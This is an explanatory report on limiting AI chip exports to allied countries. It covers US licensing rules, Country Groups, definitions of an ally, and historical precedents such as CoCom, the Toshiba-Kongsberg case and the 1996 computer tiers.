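# Limiting AI chip exports to allied countries, and how export rules decide who counts as an ally

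## How chip export licensing works and what "ally" can mean

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about who may buy the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. The most important rules are American. US companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading chips, and US law also covers chips that a factory in Taiwan makes with American technology and ships straight to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with civil and military uses, including AI chips.

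BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with China as the target. It issued a wider rule a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Restricting China's access to chips depends on what happens in other countries, because chips sold to a friendly country can be sent on to China or used remotely by a Chinese customer.

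One option is to sell AI chips only to allies, but American export law has no general definition of an ally. Instead, it has lists of countries that officials drew up over several decades for various purposes, and a set of diplomatic titles that mostly concern weapons.

### A rack of chips on its way to Doha

An export licence is the government's permission for one exporter to send stated goods to a stated recipient. A licence exception is a standing rule that lets a shipment go without a licence if it meets set conditions. Many goods need neither a licence nor an exception. An exporter who uses an exception certifies that the shipment meets its conditions, under BIS's *Part 740*, the chapter of the regulations that contains the exceptions.

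Suppose a US firm sells one rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, a current data-centre chip, to an operator in Doha, Qatar. The exporter has to work out whether the chips are powerful enough to fall under control. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and the definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over every processing unit on the chip

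MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations. This is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The speed used must be for dense matrices, without the boost some chips get from skipping zeros.

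For Rubin, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* gives a training speed of 17.5 petaflops at 8 bits. That is 17,500 trillion operations a second, and 17,500 × 8 = 140,000. At 4 bits the training speed doubles to 35 petaflops, and 35,000 × 4 is again 140,000: the bit length in the formula cancels what a chip gains by using coarser numbers. (Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference. That would come to 200,000, but it counts only if the chip reaches that speed on dense matrices.)

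The strictest control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Rubin's TPP is 29 times the higher threshold. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

The exporter next checks the destination. Qatar is on a US list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and AI chips bound for those countries generally need a licence. The exporter also has to find out who owns the operator, because a Chinese parent company would make approval far less likely. BIS has a licence exception for chips above 4,800 that their makers do not design or market for data centres, such as a very fast gaming card, but Rubin does not qualify for it.

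So the firm applies for a license. The form requires the combined TPP of the goods, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For this rack, that is 72 × 140,000, or 10,080,000. BIS then reviews the application with other agencies, and much depends on the presumption they start from. Under the 2023 rule, they presume approval for most countries, but denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

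Case-by-case review lies between the two. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced it for sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. The conditions illustrate how much a government can demand of a seller. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US volume. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must screen the people who use them remotely, and the application must list any remote users who are based in, or have owners in, China, Russia or six other places.

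Once BIS grants the licence, the exporter can ship the rack to Doha. BIS can still stop the shipment at any stage and, if it is already under way, order its return or have it unloaded at any port of call. US controls continue to apply after delivery. If the operator sells the rack to another company in Qatar or moves it abroad, that is a new transaction and may need its own licence.

The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips over the internet that it could not have bought. Since 19 November 2026, a licence has been required when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to 86 Rubin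 GPUs, fourteen more than the Doha rack contains.

### Country Groups, and where chips needed a licence

Export licensing depends largely on which Country Group a destination belongs to. BIS lists the groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, and a country can belong to several.

| Group | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine |
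| A:2 | Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, except Russia |
| A:3 | Members of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons |
| A:4 | Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except China, Russia and Belarus |
| A:5 | No stated criterion; widest access to licence exceptions |
| A:6 | No stated criterion; narrower access |
| B | Most of the world; eligible for many exceptions |
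| D:1 | Countries of national-security concern |
| D:2 | Countries of nuclear concern |
| D:3 | Countries of chemical and biological concern |
| D:4 | Countries of missile-technology concern |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo, China among them |
| E:1, E:2 | State sponsors of terrorism; Cuba, under a unilateral embargo |

Columns A:1 to A:4 list the members of international groups that coordinate export controls, except for some that the US government does not trust. China, for example, belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but is missing from A:4. BIS itself decides which countries to include in A:5 and A:6, which do not correspond to any such group. The main benefit of inclusion is License Exception STA, which lets exporters ship many sensitive goods to those countries without individual licences.

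None of these columns is a list of allies. A:5 includes Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which are neutral, but not Albania, which is a NATO member. The Philippines and Thailand have defence treaties with the United States, but they are in Group B and not in any part of Group A. The Export Compliance Training Institute, a training firm, describes Group B as a basic level of trust with respect to trade. Israel is in A:6 and in three of the D columns.

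Before November 2026, AI chips needed a licence if they were going to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in A:5 or A:6. Under this rule, exports to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam needed a licence. Exports to Israel did not, nor did exports to Malaysia and Singapore, which were in no D column. Chips also needed a licence, wherever they were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a D:5 country or in Macau. Both requirements date from November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the November 2026 rule brought the written law back to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 test and added five countries.

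### Judging a buyer by location or by headquarters

That map combines a location test, based on where the chips will be, with a headquarters test, based on who ultimately controls the company that gets them. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia passed the location test before November 2026 but failed the headquarters test.

A buyer's location is much easier to check than its ownership, because shipping papers list an address while ownership may run through several layers of holding companies, but a location test is also easier to exploit. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some in the industry seem to have concluded that the headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that it still applied. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on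 one unnamed source in the supply chain, that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone through this gap in about a year. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already notified it of the requirement by letter. Such a high figure is hard to explain if the largest seller was applying for licences all along.

Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that trade lawyers see the guidance as a clarification of existing law. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, from the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, draws the practical lesson that an exporter cannot rely on the recipient's location alone.

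Shell companies can be used to evade a headquarters test. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official whom Tolomia cites, complained that chip foundries no longer had to look harder at whether a customer was a front for a Chinese firm. Combining the two tests can also give odd results. Under the January 2026 policy, an H200 going from the United States to a company in China gets case-by-case review, but the same chip going to that company's data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

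An allies-only rule can be based on where a data centre is located or where its owner is headquartered. A location test would block chip exports to an American cloud company's data centre in a non-allied country but allow them to a Chinese-owned one in Germany. A headquarters test would do the opposite. A government can require buyers to pass both tests, but that would prevent its own companies from using the chips in data centres in much of the world.

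### Five kinds of ally

In the strict sense, an ally is a state bound to another by a mutual defence treaty. The United States has such treaties with the other 31 members of NATO, and with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, while its commitment to Thailand rests on the Manila Pact of 1954. The parties promise to treat an attack on one as a common danger, though each keeps some say over how it responds. The treaties do not require the United States to sell chips to any of them. Some countries are hard to classify even under this definition. The United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in 1986, and the Rio Treaty of 1947 formally covers Brazil and Argentina, though few people have them in mind when they talk about treaty allies.

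Under US law, the president can designate a country a "major non-NATO ally" after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The country can then borrow equipment for joint research and development, host American reserve stockpiles and receive surplus weapons on favourable terms, and its companies can bid to maintain US military equipment abroad. The title does not commit the US to defend the country that holds it. Qatar, Pakistan, Kenya and Brazil have the title, and US law treats Taiwan as if it did too.

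The other two titles are looser. The Obama administration created "Major Defense Partner" for India in 2016, and Congress then told the executive branch to make defence trade and technology sharing with India easier. The United Arab Emirates received the same title in 2024. The title comes with no fixed benefits, so India entered A:5 only in 2018, through a separate BIS rule. Singapore has been a "Major Security Cooperation Partner" since a 2005 framework agreement, which provides for joint exercises, policy talks and cooperation on defence technology, again without a promise of mutual defence.

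Some countries also have agreements with the United States on protecting classified information. Each government promises to protect the other's secrets to an agreed standard, which makes sharing possible, but the owner of a secret still decides whether to share it. India signed one in 2002, long before the United States gave it a formal title as a partner. Such an agreement is decent evidence that a country's defence ministry can keep documents safe, but weak evidence that its customs service can keep track of server racks.

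None of these statuses by itself gives a country access to AI chips, because the chip rules are based on Country Groups and headquarters, not alliances. Before November 2026, a buyer in Qatar, a major non-NATO ally, needed a licence, while an Irish-owned buyer in neutral Ireland did not. Thailand has a treaty commitment and is also a major non-NATO ally, but BIS still included it among the five countries it added that month.

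The export regulations do use alliance membership in places. For police and crime-control equipment, BIS generally reserves the licence exceptions for NATO members plus Australia, India, Japan and New Zealand. Officials apparently started with NATO and chose the other countries individually, since India has no defence treaty with the United States, while South Korea has one and is not on the list.

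### What an allies-only rule would have to contain

A government that wanted to allow AI chip exports only to allies would have to choose a test for who counts as an ally, publish the list of countries that pass, decide how to treat the rest, check compliance, and set rules for removing countries from the list.

A country could count as an ally because it has a defense treaty, holds an official title, belongs to the multilateral export-control groups, proves that its own controls work, or offers enough in negotiations. These tests produce very different lists. A treaty test includes the Philippines and excludes Switzerland, while a test based on Country Group A:5 does the opposite.

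Exporters need to be able to look up which countries qualify, so the rule needs a published list. It can name countries one by one or refer to a list kept by another body. Country Group D:5 works the second way. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its list prevails if the BIS table is out of date. A chip rule that referred to NATO membership would have admitted Sweden when it joined in 2024, and BIS would have had no say.

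An "allies only" policy usually requires exporters to get a licence for sales to other countries, rather than banning those sales outright. How strict this is depends on how the government reviews applications. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban, while a presumption of approval mostly adds paperwork, though the government also learns who is buying what.

Compliance is harder to enforce once the chips are in another country. The basic tool is the end-use check, an inspection before or after shipment to confirm that the exporter gave the correct location and recipient for the goods. Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that only Commerce investigates breaches of the export regulations and enforces the rules. However, its officers abroad need the host government's cooperation. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Unverified List when it cannot confirm that the company is what it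 claims to be. Exporters then cannot use a licence exception for any deal involving that company.

The tests differ most in how a country can lose its status. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence exception without notice. A president can withdraw major non-NATO ally status, as Joe Biden did with Afghanistan in 2022. The NATO treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so a rule based on NATO membership would need its own way of dropping a country that let chips leak. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that the agency might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. (It calls AI chips "SI" chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) A downgrade mainly affects future shipments. When BIS restated its headquarters test in May 2026, it told bona fide data-centre operators that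 they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

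## CoCom, 1949 to 1994: an embargo run by a military alliance

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies applied something close to an allies-only rule for advanced technology. They coordinated it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet Union, its allies and China, and each government enforced the embargo under its own laws. The members were countries that sold advanced technology, and each became a safe destination for the others' technology by promising to apply the same embargo.

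The embargo had a military rationale. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons, so it relied on better technology. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of US export controls, this choice committed the alliance to controlling both weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses.

### Who belonged

CoCom's founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Spain joined in 1985. The political scientist Mastanduno dates Australia's entry to April 1989, which brought membership to 17.

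By then CoCom included every NATO member except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, so all of America's partners in it were its treaty allies. But South Korea, the Philippines, Thailand and New Zealand were not members, even though they also had defence treaties with the United States. West Germany joined CoCom five years before NATO, while Spain joined NATO first and CoCom three years later.

CoCom had no treaty of its own, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. OTA doubted that they had ever put their agreement in writing. They also kept CoCom's work secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their voters or courts had looked closely at their involvement. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official cited in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), described CoCom as having a permanent staff of about a dozen, a budget of roughly $500,000 a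 year and, until well into the 1970s, no computer system.

### Three lists and a veto

CoCom kept a list of munitions, a list of nuclear items and an industrial list. Members rarely argued over the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and in the 1970s it had three parts. Members embargoed goods in the first part and limited the quantities they sold of goods in the second. They could sell goods in the third if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

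The embargo list had 86 entries in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, and had risen to 149 by 1976. These figures are outside estimates, because CoCom never published the list, though anyone could get a good idea of the industrial list by crossing out the items on the published American list that were marked as controlled by the United States alone. The number of entries is also a crude measure of strictness, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry.

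In 1978 CoCom set criteria for which items were strategic. An item qualified if it was designed for military use, if it contained unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if the target countries were so short of it that they could not make up the shortage in time during a war.

CoCom could change its lists, approve individual sales or choose target countries only if no member objected. A single government could therefore keep a new item off the lists, keep an old one on, or block another member's sale of a listed item. According to a CIA paper on CoCom, this unanimity rule made the controls stronger where members agreed, but gave each of them a veto where their security and trade interests diverged.

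### Ten metal presses for the Soviet Union

A firm that wanted to sell embargoed goods to a communist country needed an exception, a one-time permission from all of CoCom's members. Wrubel describes in a footnote how the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, tried to get one for ten metal-forming presses in 1976.

The company first applied to its own government, which refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry. Officials then reversed the decision, arguing that the Soviet Union could get such presses from France anyway, and submitted the case to CoCom.

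In Paris, national delegates met every week to consider requests like this one. Each government reviewed the case at home and sent back its recommendation. In Washington, requests went to a working group from the State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA advising. Disagreements went up to more senior committees. Members had 18 days to decide, then an automatic two-week extension, then further one-week extensions if the requesting government wanted them.

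CoCom turned the request down. The case for it depended on French sales of comparable presses, which France had never admitted. Investigators found that French exporters had shipped them without anyone asking CoCom. The Soviet Union got its presses, and the American company lost the order.

CoCom rarely refused requests for exceptions. In 1977 it rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American exporters also made more than a third of the requests that year, mostly because the United States dominated the market for computers, which accounted for over half the value of approved exceptions. It annoyed the Europeans that the United States was behind nearly all the rejections while making so many requests itself, and that Washington took so long to review cases. A GAO study of 76 requests from 1977, cited by OTA, found that the United States delayed more cases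 than other members did, and for longer, and that some US officials did not know there were deadlines.

A government that lost in CoCom could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done so about 12 times in 30 years. Governments much more often kept awkward cases away from CoCom or settled them directly with other governments, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. The low number of open breaches is therefore poor evidence of how well members complied.

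### How neutral countries earned similar treatment

An embargo by 17 countries fails if an eighteenth sells the same goods or passes them on. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the products on the CoCom lists, and by the 1980s so did several Asian economies. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act offered these countries a deal. If their export controls were comparable in practice to those of CoCom members, the United States would give them similar licensing privileges. They became known as "cooperating countries". CoCom set out what such a country had to do:

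- issue import certificates and delivery verifications;
- control the re-export of listed goods that came from CoCom members;
- control exports of listed goods that it made itself;
- help with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment;
- cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit.

The certificates worked roughly as follows. Suppose an American company sold a machine tool to a factory in Vienna. The factory asked the Austrian government for an import certificate, promising to bring the machine into Austria and not to re-export it without permission. It sent the certificate to the American seller, who used it to support the licence application. Once the machine had arrived, the Austrian authorities issued a delivery verification, which the seller could show to US officials. If no verification came, US officials had reason to suspect the machine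 had gone elsewhere.

This was a good check on diversion during the journey, but it did little to show where the machine was a year later. Knowing that depended on Austria's own export controls and on inspections. The Austrian government did at least learn from the certificate that the machine was in the country and needed to be tracked.

The United States granted the privileges in stages. Sweden got its first in July 1987. *Elements of a New Response*, another chapter of the National Academies' study, compares six other economies outside CoCom:

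| Economy | Arrangement with the US | First privileges | US licences approved / refused, 1989 | Average wait (business days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Informal | June 1986 | 1,637 / 1 | 9 |
| Finland | Informal | August 1987 | 565 / 1 | 9 |
| Austria | Informal | December 1987 | 531 / 4 | 13 |
| Singapore | Memorandum, 1987 | October 1987 | 1,294 / 3 | 10 |
| South Korea | Memorandum, 1987 | Due in late 1990 | 4,017 / 0 | 11 |
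| Taiwan | None | None | 4,960 / 12 | 17 |

Taiwan had no agreement and no formal system of export controls, yet the United States refused only 0.2% of licences for it, against 0.7% for Austria. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of cooperating, because the easiest shipments to cooperating countries no longer needed individual licences and so were not counted. Still, a country that declined to cooperate mainly had to wait about a week longer. The National Academies called the American threat to restrict exports to such countries hollow, since US industries needed those markets and the buyers could turn to other suppliers.

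Other CoCom members offered little reward either, because they seldom restricted dual-use exports to non-communist countries. Cooperating countries also had no vote and no say over what was on the list, and they had to submit their own exception requests through a member. The National Academies expected them to lose patience with this as their products improved.

One advantage of the arrangements for both sides was that neutral Switzerland, Austria and Finland could apply controls without publicly joining an embargo led by a military alliance. But the agreements were secret, so it is hard to judge what the three countries agreed to. The State Department refused to show them even to the National Academies' panel.

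### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Companies in two member countries committed the most notorious breach of CoCom's rules. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation, through a small Japanese trading firm.

CoCom banned milling machines with more than two axes from sale to the Soviet bloc. Each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn while it cuts, and a curved propeller blade needs many of them at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers to guide them. In 1983 Toshiba Machine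 sold four more machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million.

Both companies obtained export licences from their own governments by lying. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the nine-axis machines were a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler machines. Since a two-axis machine was below CoCom's threshold, the sale appeared to need no exception, and the other members had no reason to review it. The CIA paper on CoCom described this dependence on exporters to report themselves as perhaps the system's greatest weakness. Import certificates did not help, because they tracked goods moving between friendly countries.

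Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. Japanese officials said the trading firm's manager in Moscow wrote to CoCom in December 1985, after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer in the agency's internal journal, gives a clearer account of what followed. The United States raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied it. A senior Pentagon official tried again that December with better intelligence, but Japan rejected the charge, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan did so only in April, after the American press had reported the story.

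Nobody has established how much harm the machines did. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. According to King's College London, the alleged damage ranges from $1 billion to $100 billion.

There are reasons to doubt the higher figures. Only two of the machines were in place by December 1983, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that US officials had contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had similar equipment from France. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but Norwegian police did find other sources. They reported that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the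 Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, so they had a motive to prefer large numbers.

CoCom had no penalties, so it left punishment to national governments. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, or 12% of the company's exports. The chairman and president of its parent company resigned. The criminal penalties were much lighter. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The convictions were for supplying parts and software afterwards, because the three-year limit for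 prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged one manager, but its two-year limit expired in June 1987, before it could charge anyone else with breaking the export rules.

Congress wanted to punish the companies too. The Reagan administration objected that sanctions would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate just as they were improving their controls (Office of Management and Budget, *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions*, 1987). Large American companies also lobbied against a ban on Toshiba's products, because they relied on them. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers. Congress passed sanctions anyway in August 1988.

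Japan's reforms raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and the maximum trading ban from one year to three. Norway proposed extending its time limit to ten years and introducing random checks on companies. By Perle's count, six Norwegian officials handled export licensing, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. In January 1988 CoCom set up a group to define a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and members later promised to meet that standard by April 1991.

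Japan and Norway both stayed in CoCom. Expelling them would have made little sense, since a former member could sell whatever it liked to the Soviet Union. A group of exporting countries has to keep its careless members for this reason, whereas a government that is only choosing its customers can stop supplying one that lets restricted goods reach an adversary.

### What held it together

American aid gave Washington leverage over Western Europe when CoCom began. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid and did $1.8 billion of trade with the East. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never carried out the threat. OTA explains that CoCom's exceptions were partly a way to avoid doing so, because the president could more easily justify continuing aid to a country if CoCom had approved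 the sale. By 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost another 40 years, so American leverage explains its creation better than its survival.

A shared enemy explains more of CoCom's survival. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo all told OTA that they would restrict military exports even without CoCom, and that its disappearance would make only a small difference. If they were right, the embargo on weapons needed little coordination, and CoCom mattered mostly for dual-use goods, on which its members agreed least. The interviews were informal, and some officials had an interest in playing down an American-led body, but French and German officials also described it as useful.

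It also helped that a small group of countries made most of the goods. This advantage shrank as other economies learned to make them, and the agreements with cooperating countries only partly restored it.

The longest-running dispute was about what to control. The United States always wanted to control more than its allies did, and kept a longer list of its own. In the late 1980s that list had 214 categories, only 124 of which matched CoCom's. American companies complained that the extra controls lost them sales to European and Japanese competitors.

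The allies' main complaint was that US controls still applied to goods after delivery, so a French company needed an American licence to re-export American equipment. No other member required this. French officials suspected Washington of delaying these licences to help American competitors, while other Europeans blamed bureaucracy. The controls also hurt the United States, because foreign companies designed American parts out of their products to escape them. The National Academies call this "de-Americanization".

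America's allies accepted that the Soviet Union was a threat, but in two disputes they did not accept that pipelines were a military matter. In 1962 Washington wanted to stop them from selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it went through NATO because it knew that Britain would say no in CoCom. West Germany gave in and made its companies cancel their contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe. In 1982 the United States extended its controls on oil and gas equipment to companies abroad, some of which had already signed contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. According to the National Academies, this damaged long-standing commercial relationships and America's reputation as a supplier.

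The United States did not fully trust its partners' controls. The Export Administration Act required the president to certify which CoCom members and cooperating countries met its standards. Most exports to certified countries would have needed no licence, but by 1991 no president had certified any.

### Why it ended, and the list that outlived it

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc fell apart. In June 1990 its members removed 30 entries from the industrial list, agreed to replace the rest with a shorter "core list", and relaxed some controls for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Western governments now wanted Russia to reform and trade with them, and it was hard to justify letting any one of them veto another's sales to Russia. They closed CoCom on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and gave no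 member a veto over another's exports.

The membership list survived in American regulations for another two decades. When the Commerce Department drew up its table of Country Groups in March 1996, it named columns A:2, A:3 and A:4 after the international groups they represented but left the heading of A:1 blank. In the 2004 edition, BIS marks exactly the 17 members of CoCom in that column. A footnote identifies eight "cooperating countries": Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. Under these listings, exporters could send some controlled goods to both sets of countries without a licence.

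BIS was still using the same 17 members and eight cooperating countries in November 2011. By then Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had been in NATO for 12 years but had no mark in A:1. Hong Kong was still a cooperating country, 14 years after Britain handed it back to China. BIS replaced the CoCom members in A:1 with the Wassenaar countries on 21 May 2015.

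## The US computer tiers of 1996: access set by country and computing power

Less than two years after CoCom closed, the United States sorted all countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, which weather forecasters, engineers and nuclear weapons designers all used. President Clinton announced the change in October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, put it into force in January 1996. Whether a sale needed a licence then depended on the buyer's country and the machine's computing power. US rules for AI chips still use both criteria, and in January 2025 BIS briefly returned to country tiers.

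The rules measured computing power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) rates a desktop PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS. A computer of 2,000 MTOPS, the lowest limit for most of the world, had about as much computing power as five such PCs.

### Four tiers

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains the country lists and limits. The country counts are GAO's.

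| Tier | Countries | Examples | Sales that needed a licence | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, Mexico | None | None needed |
| 2 | 106 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, Brazil | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Approval |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Civilian buyers: above 7,000 MTOPS. Military buyers and weapons programmes: above 2,000 | Approval for civilians, case by case for the rest |
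| 4 | 7 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost all | Denial |

Officials used six criteria to place each country in a tier: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation and export-control groups, how well its own export controls worked, its overall relations with the United States, any UN sanctions against it, and its licensing history. A defence treaty was not one of the criteria.

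Tier 1 looked a lot like CoCom. It consisted of America's 16 former CoCom partners, six of the eight "cooperating countries", Iceland, Mexico and four European microstates. The other two cooperating countries, Hong Kong and South Korea, were left out. South Korea, a treaty ally, was in tier 2 with Burma and Somalia, and Israel was in tier 3 with China and Russia. Some placements are hard to explain by any of the criteria. Andorra, which lies between France and Spain, was in tier 3, and officials listed Laos in both tier 2 and tier 3.

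### One computer, three buyers

Suppose that in 1996 an American company sold the same 12,000-MTOPS computer to universities in Munich, Seoul and Bangalore.

The company needed no licence for the Munich sale and only had to record the date, the buyer, the price, and the computer's power and intended use. It needed a licence for the Seoul sale because the machine was above 10,000 MTOPS, but it could expect to get one.

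It also needed a licence for Bangalore, and officials could attach conditions to that licence. The Bureau of Export Administration listed 36 possible conditions, including guards around the clock, daily inspection of usage logs, a quarterly audit at the buyer's expense, and a ban on connecting the computer to any outside network. The Indian government would have had to certify the buyer's security plan. In practice the US government left most of this to the exporter. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring.

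The company could have shipped a smaller machine of 5,000 MTOPS to all three universities without a licence. But if the buyer in Bangalore was a missile laboratory, the 2,000-MTOPS limit applied and the company needed a licence. The company itself had to work out which kind of customer it had. If the company used the exemption, the buyer could not let nationals of tier 4 countries run programs on the machine, on site or remotely, a restriction that came three decades before BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips.

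### Unlicensed sales to Russia and China

The new system removed most of the paperwork. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, while exports rose from about 300 machines to 3,330. The friendly countries in tier 1 bought 72% of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997. China bought 77 machines in that period and India 19, all without individual licences.

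Some computers exported without a licence went to buyers that should have needed one, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and one to a military buyer in China. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Some companies did not know who their customers were because they sold to foreign dealers who resold the machines.

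Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The act also required Commerce to visit each of these computers after delivery.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters sent in 938 notices in the first year or so, and officials let 828 of the sales go ahead. They required licence applications for 101, of which they approved 16 and denied 6. They returned the other 79 without a decision, which blocked those sales, though some exporters then supplied a computer of less than 2,000 MTOPS. Nine of the sales that drew objections were to buyers that had already received American computers without a licence.

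The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales and the Defense Department to 55. Commerce, which ran the system, objected to three. (It told GAO that agencies often do not object once another has done so.)

The visits went less well. Commerce completed them for 27% of the machines exported in the first year:

| Country | Computers exported | Computers visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
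| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

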